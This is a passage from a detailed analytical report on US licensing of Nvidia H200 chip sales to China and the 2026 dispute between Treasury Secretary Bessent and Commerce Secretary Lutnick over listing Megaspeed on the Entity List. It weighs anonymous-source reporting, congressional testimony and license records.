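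Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, disputed this in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He wrote that CloudMatrix matched Nvidia's system by using more than five times as many chips, and that China didn't have enough chips. He argued that a country's total computing power is what counts in AI development, and put the American share of the world's total at roughly 75 percent. He also called Huawei's production figures misleading, because an analysis of the 910C had found critical components made by TSMC in Taiwan and by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Commerce had since cracked down on the TSMC supply, he wrote, and the chip Huawei planned to make in China next, the 910D, was a step backward.

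The two sides disagree mainly about how many chips China can make for itself. If Huawei can produce millions of good ones, H200 sales partly replace Huawei's own; otherwise, nearly every H200 adds to China's computing power. In his letter, Moolenaar makes a good case that Chinese supply was still short at the end of 2025, but a weaker one about how long the shortage would last.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, raised objections that had little to do with Huawei. In a letter to Lutnick on 3 December, before Trump's announcement, they said Chinese buyers would compete with American start-ups, universities and national laboratories for a limited supply of chips (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They also pointed out that the Justice Department had just charged people with trying to smuggle the same type of chip to China. The certifications and volume cap in BIS's rule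 addressed the supply objection, at least on paper, but the rule couldn't resolve the awkwardness of prosecuting people for supplying a product that the government was about to license.

The security objection came up again at a House hearing in January. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the decision in the administration's first public testimony on the new policy.

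In a CNBC interview in November 2025, a month before Trump's decision on the H200, Bessent said there might be a case for later selling China the more advanced Blackwell. He called Blackwell the "crown jewel" of Nvidia's chips but said, hedging with an "I don't know", that in 12 or 24 months it could be "two, three, four down their chip stack", and at that point "they could be sold on".

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, objected in the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips* that the government should compare Blackwell with the best chip Huawei could make at the time, not with Nvidia's newer products. Under Bessent's test, a chip becomes safe to sell once Nvidia makes better ones, even if China still can't make anything close to it.

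Bessent's remark is consistent with his later position on Megaspeed, since someone can favor licensed sales of aging chips and still want to punish a company suspected of evading the rules to get current ones. The remark also makes it hard to describe the November 2026 argument as one between a Treasury that wanted to keep chips from China and a Commerce Department that wanted to sell them.

### What Lutnick and Kessler told Congress

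Permission to sell did not immediately lead to sales. By early February, Nvidia had not agreed to some of the proposed conditions, including the requirement to screen the chips' users. At a hearing on 10 February, Lutnick said that Commerce had worked out the "very detailed" terms with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them. When asked whether he trusted China to respect the restrictions, he deferred to Trump, according to Alper and Lawder's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*.

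On 22 April Lutnick told a Senate hearing, "We have not sold them chips as of yet." He now attributed the delay to Beijing, which he said had not let Chinese companies buy the H200 because it wanted them to invest in China's own chip industry. He also assured senators that the United States was not selling its "best chips", meaning Blackwell, to China "under any circumstance", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, replied that the administration was still offering China "incredibly powerful chips" that China couldn't otherwise get.

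Lutnick's explanation weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent. If Beijing limits purchases to protect Huawei and other domestic manufacturers, American permission to sell will do little to slow those companies. His explanation also meant that the harm Moolenaar feared had not yet happened, since the chips had not arrived.

At the same hearing, Lutnick backed away from an earlier pledge to bring back the affiliates rule in November. He called it "a smart thing" to consider, but said it was part of the balance of the whole trade agreement. He said Trump led China policy with a team that included Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, adding, "I focus on the rest of the world," according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

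On 5 May, Coons wrote to Lutnick asking how many H200s Commerce had licensed for China and how many had shipped by 30 April. He also asked about future licenses and requested an answer within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). It was sensible to ask about licenses and shipments separately, because Lutnick had testified about sales, and Commerce can license many chips before any are shipped.

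A BIS summary dated 11 May, six days after Coons's letter, recorded approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips and marked them "approved, not shipped". The summary supports Lutnick's statement that China had not received any H200s. But unless BIS granted nearly all of the licenses after he spoke, less than three weeks earlier, anyone who took his testimony as a sign that little was happening would have been badly mistaken.

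Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that shipments of H200s had begun but were "very few". He added that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status. Reuters reported the same day that a unit of ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications company, was among the latest buyers to win approval, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

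Sales picked up after Kessler's testimony. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was letting in limited deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in China in the quarter it reported in November. It then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported the halt on 18 November.

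### The license records

The public learned the size of the licensing program on 19 November 2026, when Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

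On 19 December, eleven days after Trump's announcement and before BIS had written the rule, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

All four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licenses. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. The four companies' 272,000 chips are about 31 percent of the total BIS approved, but nobody has published a breakdown of what Nvidia and AMD shipped. The licenses may have been consistent with the January rule, which excludes military users and companies on the Entity List but doesn't mention the Pentagon's separate list.

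Critics and defenders of the program interpreted the same figures differently. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved licenses "with little scrutiny". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said BIS wasn't approving everything "willy nilly", since it had approved only about one chip in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

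Rasgon's ratio shows that BIS limited the quantity of chips, but it isn't good evidence of how carefully BIS examined the buyers, because an agency could cut every order by three quarters without rejecting a single customer. The volume cap alone would have ruled out many of the requests unless American sales had been very high, since exporting 3.4 million chips would have required sales of nearly seven million chips of the same models in the United States.

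The applications themselves are better evidence about scrutiny. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every one. Several Nvidia applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast described as suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times reported in November 2026 that both firms had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Reporters had found similarly empty offices at Megaspeed a year earlier. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales involving the two firms, only that it would be of "tremendous concern" if it had.

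The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, citing three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Nvidia described a slow process that took more than half a year and ended in "strict conditions and limited volumes". Both accounts could be true, because an official has most reason to press his staff when applications are moving slowly.

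Commerce defended its licensing by citing the January rule, which it said imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS also said that several agencies consult on license decisions. If so, other departments could have objected to the H200 licenses, but the published totals don't show whether any did.

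### No new Chinese companies on the Entity List

At the July hearing Meeks complained that Commerce had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. He said Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in his negotiations with China. Kessler answered that it was important to enforce the restrictions on the Chinese companies already on the list.

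Enforcement matters, but it does not replace new listings. With the affiliates rule suspended, BIS again had to add listed companies' subsidiaries one at a time, and it was not doing so for Chinese companies.

Reuters had reported a fuller explanation in June, citing two anonymous people familiar with the matter. They said Commerce had held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as national security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies. This account fits both the gap in listings and Lutnick's testimony that the affiliates rule depended on the trade agreement.

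The one change to the Entity List came on 10 November 2025, the day the suspension of the affiliates rule took effect, when BIS removed Arrow China Electronics Trading and six aliases of a related Hong Kong company. BIS cited new information and promises of better compliance, and did not mention the truce. Removals must be unanimous, so Commerce could not have made this one alone.

Republicans at the July hearing were unhappy with Kessler too. Representative Bill Huizenga asked why BIS's guidance of 31 May let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. The guidance had confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed licenses for advanced chips. Kessler said companies without a license should report the violation themselves, and Huizenga replied, "That is just a frickin' circle that you talk in."

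Megaspeed posed a similar problem, since it was suspected of helping Chinese customers get chips they could not buy directly. Kessler told the committee that he did not want to replace the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but that BIS would take further action on chips and AI. Four days earlier, the Trump administration had made it easier to export Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates.

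The truce plausibly explains Commerce's reluctance to list Chinese companies, but it explains less about Megaspeed, which was registered in Singapore and said to be operating in Malaysia. Listing Megaspeed might still have angered Beijing, because the company had Chinese customers and was suspected of having Chinese owners. Lutnick had told the Senate that Bessent was on the team handling China while he himself dealt with the rest of the world, which would make a Singapore company suspected of supplying China a matter for both of them.

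## The argument inside the administration, May to 5 November 2026

The administration argued about Megaspeed in private for months before Bessent criticized Commerce on television. Almost everything known about those arguments comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters in November 2026, and the resulting articles cite no minutes or written orders.

### Rubio's memo

In the spring of 2026 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw the drafting of a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO's Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 8 November, which said the memo warned top officials that Jensen Huang was "in a close relationship with a Chinese spy". The alleged spy was Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The Times cited "multiple people briefed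 on the matter" without naming them. The government has not released the memo, according to Public Trust Tracker.

Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop: Commerce Department received national security warning on Nvidia CEO affair* that a memo circulated before Trump's trip to China on 13–15 May. It drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and a chip-smuggling investigation of Megaspeed. Multiple unnamed sources told the news site Axios that Lutnick received a copy. Commerce did not comment. One source later told the same reporters that someone had handed Lutnick the memo in person.

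The memo can't have been Lutnick's first warning about the chips. His department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Senator Cotton had written to him about it in October 2025. The new information was more likely the relationship with Jensen Huang and the fact that the president's national security adviser took it seriously.

On 14 May, while Trump was in China, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Commerce had granted some of the licenses earlier. Nvidia had disclosed an H200 license in February, and the BIS summary of 11 May showed approvals for nearly 880,000 chips. The approvals look worse if they came after Lutnick received the memo, but without the memo's exact date, it is impossible to tell how many did.

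Rubio had been frustrated for months that Chinese firms were getting Nvidia's advanced chips, and he decided that Trump needed to know about the relationship, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Rubio Lit the Match On the Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026). If so, Rubio already had a position in the argument over chips when he sponsored the memo.

The Washington Post reported that Rubio had written a new brief from a CIA report, "recasting the agency's reporting in his own more assertive terms". Anzalone (2026) notes in *Rubio Rewrote Intelligence About Jensen Huang's Affair* that the Post relied on one unnamed source. "Recasting" could mean that Rubio wrote more bluntly than the CIA or that he went beyond its evidence. According to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports White House Rift Over China Tech* (2026), Newsweek also said Rubio knew the memo would leak,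 but it named no source for this claim about his state of mind.

### The espionage suspicion

The New York Times reported that US intelligence had identified Alice Huang as a spy for China's Ministry of State Security, but CNN reported that the CIA was not yet convinced. Senior officials at the White House, the FBI and the CIA were still debating the question on 26 November, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026). The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's return* (2026) reported that they largely agreed on the underlying intelligence but disagreed about whether it meant she worked for Beijing.

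US officials told congressional staff that the ministry may have been surveilling Alice Huang and that it sought information from her after the affair began, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. Someone whom an intelligence service watches and questions may be its agent, its target or an unwilling source. The phrase "Chinese spy" in Rubio's memo therefore treats as settled the point on which the agencies disagreed.

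In early December, CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke on the record about his concerns over Chinese intelligence links in the Nvidia affair and said that Jensen Huang should have disclosed the relationship, according to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026).

China denies the allegation about Alice Huang. Jensen Huang acknowledged the affair on 8 November. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe the affair had compromised national security secrets. Jensen Huang resigned that week but returned as chief executive within days, after Trump declared that he was not a security threat. No public evidence shows that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

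Suspected chip diversion can justify an Entity List entry, so the government could act against Megaspeed without determining whether its former chief executive was a spy.

Accounts conflict on what Trump knew. Unnamed sources told the Times that he heard about the relationship in a briefing in October 2025. The paper also reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter and an unnamed US official, that Rubio warned him on the way to China in May. Rubio had just learned that Jensen Huang, who was not originally invited, would join the delegation at a refueling stop in Alaska. CNN reported the same account, citing one source.

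On 9 November, when asked whether he had known at the time, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." He also said that day that intelligence officials might have shown him the memo, but "it didn't make much of an impact on me". Jensen Huang went on the trip.

### The approvals in May and August

*Scoop: Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on 5 November. Caputo and Curi interviewed six unnamed high-level sources. Some had heard the discussions, and others had only been briefed on them. The article doesn't say how many of the six vouched for each approval.

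Trump's May approval came in the same month as the memo. At a later meeting, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing", one source said. The article gives only the month for the August approval, and it does not report where Trump gave either approval, what he said or whether anyone wrote it down.

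According to the sources, nothing followed mainly because Lutnick stalled. One official said Lutnick had previously met privately with Trump to change the president's mind about the export limit. Another described "an ongoing concern with Howard and this issue".

The article doesn't say what Trump told Lutnick in the private meeting, so the meeting could help Lutnick's case as much as hurt it. If Lutnick talked Trump out of an approval, Commerce was following the president's latest decision, and the other secretaries had lost the argument in a meeting they didn't attend. If Trump held to his approval, Commerce was ignoring him. Trump came closest to answering on the record on 16 November, when he said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it," which fits either version.

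Kessler, the head of BIS, had received repeated warnings about Megaspeed at meetings of the cabinet secretaries' deputies, where he answered, "That's a decision for the secretary," according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop: Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. Swanson and Mickle (2026) reported the same thing in the Times, also from unnamed people, in *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair*. They add that the deputies were discussing whether to blacklist Megaspeed.

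Kessler's answer may describe how Commerce worked under Lutnick, but the rules gave the decision to the End-User Review Committee. State or Defense could have responded by filing a formal proposal, but no such proposal appears in these accounts.

Curi and Caputo checked the Federal Register and found that Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. Their sources said Lutnick had spent that year "undoing" other officials' efforts on Megaspeed because he feared an escalation of the trade war. A general freeze on listings would have kept Megaspeed off the list even without special favor to the company or Nvidia.

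### What "action" meant

Caputo and Curi never define the action Trump approved. They describe it as a crackdown on "companies" suspected of diverting chips, as "the export controls, particularly on Megaspeed" and as an "export limit". The first two descriptions could refer to Entity List entries for several companies, while the last sounds more like a rule covering a whole region.

Other reports support both readings. Bessent's question on 5 November was about the Entity List, and the Times account is about restrictions on Megaspeed alone. But *Lutnick Fights for His Job as Trump Aides Blame Him* (Schwartz, McGraw and Dawsey, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, supports the reading that a wider rule was at issue. It reports that Lutnick's critics also accused his department of hindering efforts to crack down on AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia.

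BIS eventually did both. Its rule on chips for Southeast Asia and Brazil took effect on 19 November, and it listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November. The 5 November decision therefore most likely covered Megaspeed's listing, and probably a rule as well. The reporting doesn't support even a good guess about May and August.

Whether Trump approved a rule or a listing in May affects who was to blame for the delay. BIS writes the export rules, so the other departments would have had to wait for Commerce to draft a rule. They could have sought a listing through their own procedure, at least formally.

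### The meetings of 5 November

By 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang had become a public scandal. On 4 November, the Republican chairmen of three House committees had asked him to attend a closed briefing, writing that Congress had to determine the extent of the risk to US national security.

Lutnick met with Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room that day. According to one source briefed on the meeting, Bessent asked Lutnick, "How come Megaspeed isn't on the entities list?" Axios's sources said Lutnick stammered and then replied, "I don't know. I'll look into it." One of those sources dismissed the answer, saying Lutnick had been resisting action since he received Rubio's memo.

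The Times reported a different reply. People briefed on the exchange told Swanson and Mickle that Lutnick had told Bessent Commerce could now move quickly to restrict Megaspeed. He could have said both in the same conversation, first that he didn't know and then that he would act. But he looks evasive in the Axios account and cooperative, if late, in the Times account.

The others sided with Bessent. Lutnick appeared to agree, then muttered, "I need to check with the president," according to Caputo and Curi. Someone in the room answered, "Great. Why don't we do it today?" The sources said Lutnick's remark worried the others, who had several times expected Commerce to impose the controls and then seen nothing happen.

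At around 5 p.m. the group went to the Oval Office. Trump phoned Elon Musk, whom the article calls his tech adviser, and Musk supported the controls. Only Lutnick objected, warning that they "will start a trade war with China". Trump overruled him, saying, "Let's get it done."

Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick said, "I'll develop some options and come back." One source said on 11 November, six days later, that the others had told him the president had already decided and that his job was to carry out the decision. The source added, "Well, it still hasn't happened."

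The sources took Lutnick's offer as another delay, and they may have been right. It could also have been the ordinary next step, if Trump had approved a crackdown in general terms and someone still had to choose between a listing, a rule and private notices to Nvidia and other sellers. Trump's order, "Let's get it done," was vague enough to allow that reading. But two earlier approvals had led to nothing, so the other secretaries had little reason to interpret Lutnick's offer so charitably.

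It is odder that they needed Trump, because the secretaries of state, defense and the Treasury were all in the Situation Room and their departments could have outvoted Commerce on listing Megaspeed, if the Treasury took part and a proposal was in circulation. Going to Trump made sense if they wanted a wider rule, if Commerce was refusing to circulate a proposal, or if they expected Lutnick to appeal to the president anyway.

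### Lutnick's trade-war objection

Lutnick had reason to worry about China's reaction. The trade truce rested partly on the suspension of the affiliates rule, which BIS filed to extend on the day of the Oval Office meeting, and China did not extend its own concessions until four days later. A crackdown that week would have come while the two sides were renewing the truce and before Trump's trip to Asia later in the month, when he was due to meet China's president.

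If Reuters was right in June that the government had withheld more than 100 listings, the caution Lutnick defended in November had been government policy all year.

According to one source, who gave no examples, the others in the Oval Office replied that "China is already doing to us what Lutnick warned would happen". That reply was incomplete, because China was still holding back some of its own measures under the truce and could do more.

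A better answer to the fear of retaliation is that Bessent and Greer both wanted to go ahead with the listing. By Lutnick's own account they were on Trump's China team, and they had the most to lose if the truce collapsed. Megaspeed was also a Singapore company, so the United States could present its listing as action against smuggling. And if fear of retaliation were enough to protect Megaspeed, it would protect any company with Chinese customers for as long as the truce lasted.

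Newsweek also attributed to Lutnick the familiar argument that chip sales keep China dependent on American suppliers, and contrasted it with Bessent's wish to restrict those sales. The argument may justify selling licensed H200s, but it is a poor defense of not acting against Megaspeed, because Megaspeed had ordered Blackwell systems, which Lutnick himself had ruled out selling to China.

### What Commerce denied

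Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said of the first Axios report, "This is false. Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation." When the reporters came back later on 11 November with the longer account, she again denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. She would not immediately comment on the rest of the account, which included the three approvals, the Oval Office meeting, the call to Musk, the trade-war warning and the offer to develop options.

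Her denial is on the record, while the accusations are all anonymous. But two news organizations reported the confrontation, and their differing versions of Lutnick's reply suggest that they weren't simply repeating the same source. They may still have talked to people in the same few offices. Trump's advisers were by then shifting blame for the scandal toward Lutnick, according to the Journal's sources. The sources Axios quoted were plainly hostile to him. His rivalry with Bessent went back to the presidential transition, when both men wanted to be Treasury secretary.

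Bessent did not say whether the exchange took place. "We don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Bessent points finger at Lutnick as Nvidia row ignites Washington blame game* (2026).

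## Bessent's public accusation and the replies, 11 to 22 November 2026

Before 11 November 2026, the public knew only parts of the Megaspeed argument. The Financial Times had reported that Commerce was delaying a listing that several agencies wanted, and the New York Times had reported that Commerce's investigation stopped after Nvidia's lawyer got in touch. On 11 November, Curi and Caputo published two Axios reports, one on the Situation Room meeting and one on Trump's three approvals. The reports turned a dispute between departments into a personal one between Bessent and Lutnick.

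On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, and two people familiar with the situation told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out (Renshaw, Landay and Shepardson, 2026, *White House weighs Lutnick's ouster after Nvidia scandal*). People who spoke to Schwartz and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal said some of Trump's political allies had already suggested this to him. Earlier that Thursday, a White House official said that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary". After Reuters reported the discussions, neither the White House nor the Commerce Department immediately responded to its questions.

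### Jensen Huang's eleven days out of office

Nvidia's announcement of Jensen Huang's resignation did not mention his conduct. Trump at first wanted Apple's Tim Cook to replace Huang, but by 16 November he had said that he "would not mind" if Nvidia took Huang back and that Huang had "learned a big lesson" (CBS News, *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Nvidia's board hired a search firm on 13 November, and a source told Fox Business that the board was not considering Huang's return. Bessent publicly urged the company to pick an outsider. A petition for Huang's return, which Elon Musk supported, reportedly gathered more than 177,000 names, though some Nvidia employees told the Journal that someone had added their names without permission.

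Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Moments before the announcement, Trump told a PBS reporter that he expected it "soon" (Rumpf, 2026, *Trump Spilled on Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return to PBS Reporter*). Huang later told lawmakers that Vice President JD Vance had assured the board that Huang was no threat to national security and had argued for his return. Bessent therefore lost on this question in the same weeks that he was accusing Lutnick of failing to do what the president wanted.

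### What Bessent said on television

On the morning of 13 November, Bessent was asked on CNBC about the reported tension with Lutnick. According to Rogelberg, he began by saying, "There was coordination." He said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Trade Representative's office and "War" (the administration's name for the Defense Department) "were in favor of putting Megaspeed on the entity list for months". Mollman quotes the rest of his answer: "But Commerce has the pen, Commerce BIS has the pen," and anyone who wanted to know more would "have to ask them about their internal processes".

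Bessent said he was frustrated because Trump had "made it very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026), an Associated Press story, described his comments as "an unusually public rebuke". *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) noted that Bessent did not deny the tension with Lutnick.

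Bessent added that any leakage of chips gives China an advantage and hurts American companies, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). Estimates of the leakage vary widely. The Information reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years. At the time, Reuters put Megaspeed's purchases since June 2024 at more than $4.8 billion, so the higher figure would require Megaspeed to have bought much more than that since June 2024, or a good deal before then. Company records that Reuters later reviewed make larger purchases plausible but don't show where the chips went. Megaspeed denies sending any to China.

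On 20 November, CNBC asked Bessent whether he and Lutnick disagreed about chip exports. "I think we're all committed to following President Trump's instructions," he said, adding that he expected "the proper chip restrictions" to be in place. BIS had already issued its rule on overseas data centers.

Bessent was blunter on CBS's *Face the Nation* on 22 November. Asked whether the government should blacklist Megaspeed while it investigated, he replied, "We at Treasury and several other departments have pushed for it." But he said the new rule "may be more important" than a listing, according to *John Kennedy Jokes Bessent, Lutnick Could 'Stab Each Other'* (Mollman, 2026). He also complained that Nvidia had not explained its compliance practices, although the administration had contacted its interim leadership, directors and lawyers. Nvidia brought Jensen Huang back the next day.

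Bessent used stronger language about the departments' role in the later interview. On 13 November he said they had been "in favor", which could mean only that they expressed an opinion in a meeting. On 22 November he said they had "pushed". He may simply have chosen a livelier word, and neither word shows whether any department filed a proposal to list the company.

### Did four departments want the listing for months?

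Bessent's first claim is probably true, though the only evidence for it is his own word and many anonymous sources. His word carries some weight because he knew the Treasury's position firsthand and had sat in meetings with the heads of the other three agencies. He was also the first cabinet member to put his name to a charge that officials had been making anonymously.

The anonymous accounts agree with him and cover an earlier period. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers about Megaspeed since the fall of 2025, according to Curi and Caputo. Even if their sources were right only about the meeting that followed Rubio's memo, the Treasury and Defense had wanted some kind of action well before November. The State Department very likely had too, judging by the memo. It is least clear when the Trade Representative's office joined them, since the accounts first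 place Greer at the 5 November meeting.

Commerce never clearly disputed the claim that the four departments had favored a listing since the spring. Both that claim and Commerce's denial of the Situation Room conversation could be true.

The claim is weak because it omits that Bessent was one of the people in charge of the trade truce that the freeze on listings protected. He could consistently have supported the freeze and still wanted an exception for a Singapore company suspected of smuggling. But a viewer of the CNBC interview would have thought that only the Commerce Department had been reluctant to list companies, when that reluctance had been the administration's policy.

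### Did Commerce have the pen?

In government, the office that "has the pen" drafts the document, and in that sense Bessent was right. The End-User Review Committee has the final say, or the president does on appeal, but Mollman, and probably many viewers, took Bessent to mean that Commerce did.

Three of the four agencies he named could have outvoted Commerce there if the Treasury took part in the case. If it did not, State and Defense would have needed either the support of the Energy Department, whose view of Megaspeed is unknown, or a decision at a higher level.

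No vote on Megaspeed is known to have taken place before November. Bessent mentioned "coordination", which could mean anything from a formal proposal to a few phone calls. Axios explained who sits on the committee, but its sources described only arguments among cabinet secretaries and their deputies, with no mention of a vote.

The committee has 30 days to vote on a proposal, so months of support without a vote suggest that no department filed one or that Commerce never circulated one. Otherwise, every member must have agreed to postpone the vote, including the departments that supposedly favored a listing.

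A committee vote followed by an appeal could also have taken a long time, but Bessent would then have had a vote to cite and every reason to cite it. His reference to Commerce's "internal processes" best fits an uncirculated proposal, since a committee vote is not internal to Commerce. He may also have meant a rule, which Commerce does draft, or have been speaking loosely on live television.

The government's files should contain the answer. On 12 November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons told Lutnick, Rubio and the White House to preserve all documents about Nvidia's exports of advanced chips to China and the related security risks. A proposal to list Megaspeed that shows its filing date would be among the most useful of these documents.

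Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, thought the delay was out of the ordinary, whatever the procedure. He told Cameron (2026), in *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony*, that it "absolutely would be unusual" for Commerce to go against the advice of departments such as the Treasury and the Pentagon during an investigation. His comment suggests that departments normally expect Commerce to follow their advice without their having to force a vote, which may be why nobody called one.

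Wilcox is less convincing on timing. He said that blacklisting Megaspeed "absolutely should have happened the moment an investigation started". The investigation started in 2024, so by his standard the Biden administration was already late. An investigator may also open a case on a suspicious pattern of orders to find the specific facts that the EAR require for a listing, and a public listing can warn a suspect to move its hardware. Those objections were much weaker by the summer of 2025, by which time Commerce had Nvidia's records and had questioned Alice Huang.

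### Did Trump want China to get nothing above the H100?

Bessent's third claim is wrong about Trump's public policy. Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, and Nvidia had since shipped some there under license.

Trump must have known what he had allowed, because he bargained over it. Jensen Huang told lawmakers in closed-door testimony that the president "started at 50 percent" for the government's share of the proceeds. Huang suggested 15 percent, the figure from an earlier deal on a weaker chip called the H20, and accepted Trump's final figure of 25 percent.

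The export rules also treated the H100 like the H200, both before and after the January 2026 change.

Bessent may have meant to say "H200s", which would have made the sentence accurate. It is easy to get one digit wrong in a live interview, and a year earlier he had described Blackwell as the chip to protect. He may instead have been recalling a private instruction from Trump, but that instruction would have contradicted the president's own announcement.

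The error makes little difference to the case against Megaspeed, because the company had ordered Blackwell systems, which were off limits to China wherever Bessent drew the line. It matters more to his criticism of Lutnick. Commerce issued H200 licenses to carry out Trump's decision, regardless of how quickly or carefully it did so. If Trump had forbidden everything above the H100, every one of those licenses would have defied him.

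### How Commerce, Megaspeed and Congress responded

The Associated Press, Axios and Fortune all asked the Commerce Department about Bessent's CNBC remarks on 13 November, but none had yet received an answer when it published.

The Commerce Department's fullest reply that month was its joint statement with the Justice Department, which also defended the administration's wider record. The statement said that under Trump, six investigations had led to charges against 17 defendants for smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars, and that Commerce's fines in export cases had reached 18 times the amount under Biden (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*).

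Those figures are evidence that the administration did not ignore chip smuggling, but they don't explain why Megaspeed was missing from the list, which is what Bessent had asked. Fines and prosecutions punish past conduct, often years afterward, while a listing restricts what a company can buy from the day it takes effect. Megaspeed was not under that restriction when the departments issued their statement.

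Megaspeed said on 12 November that it took American export law "extremely seriously" and would work with the US government. Three days later it told the Associated Press that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and had no position there, and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. If the date is right, she left about two months after American agents interviewed her. Her departure removes one reason for restricting the company, but it does not resolve the suspicion about where the company's chips went, and Megaspeed bought most of those chips while she was there.

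Republicans in Congress were divided. Representative Bill Huizenga told Politico that he didn't think Lutnick had "been very responsive" and complained that BIS was slow to brief lawmakers. Representative Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said it was too early to blame Lutnick. Brian Mast, who published the chip license records a week later, said he had confidence in Lutnick but wanted Congress to investigate how Commerce approved chip exports.

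### Trump's defense of Lutnick

Trump's support for Lutnick on 16 November was more awkward. As he left the White House for Asia, he told reporters that Lutnick "might have delayed" the Megaspeed listing. He defended the delay as diplomatically necessary, according to a CNBC report summarized in 陳's *川普：黃仁勳回鍋無妨 不換盧特尼克* (2026). On replacing Lutnick, he said, "No, he's done a very good job" (Talking Points Memo, *Trump Is Not Going to Pin Nvidia Blame on Lutnick*, 2026).

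Trump had now conceded on the record that there may have been a delay, which Commerce had not done. He had also supplied a respectable motive for one. If Lutnick held back to protect relations with China, he was acting on a concern that Trump shared, especially that day, when Trump was on his way to meet Xi Jinping.

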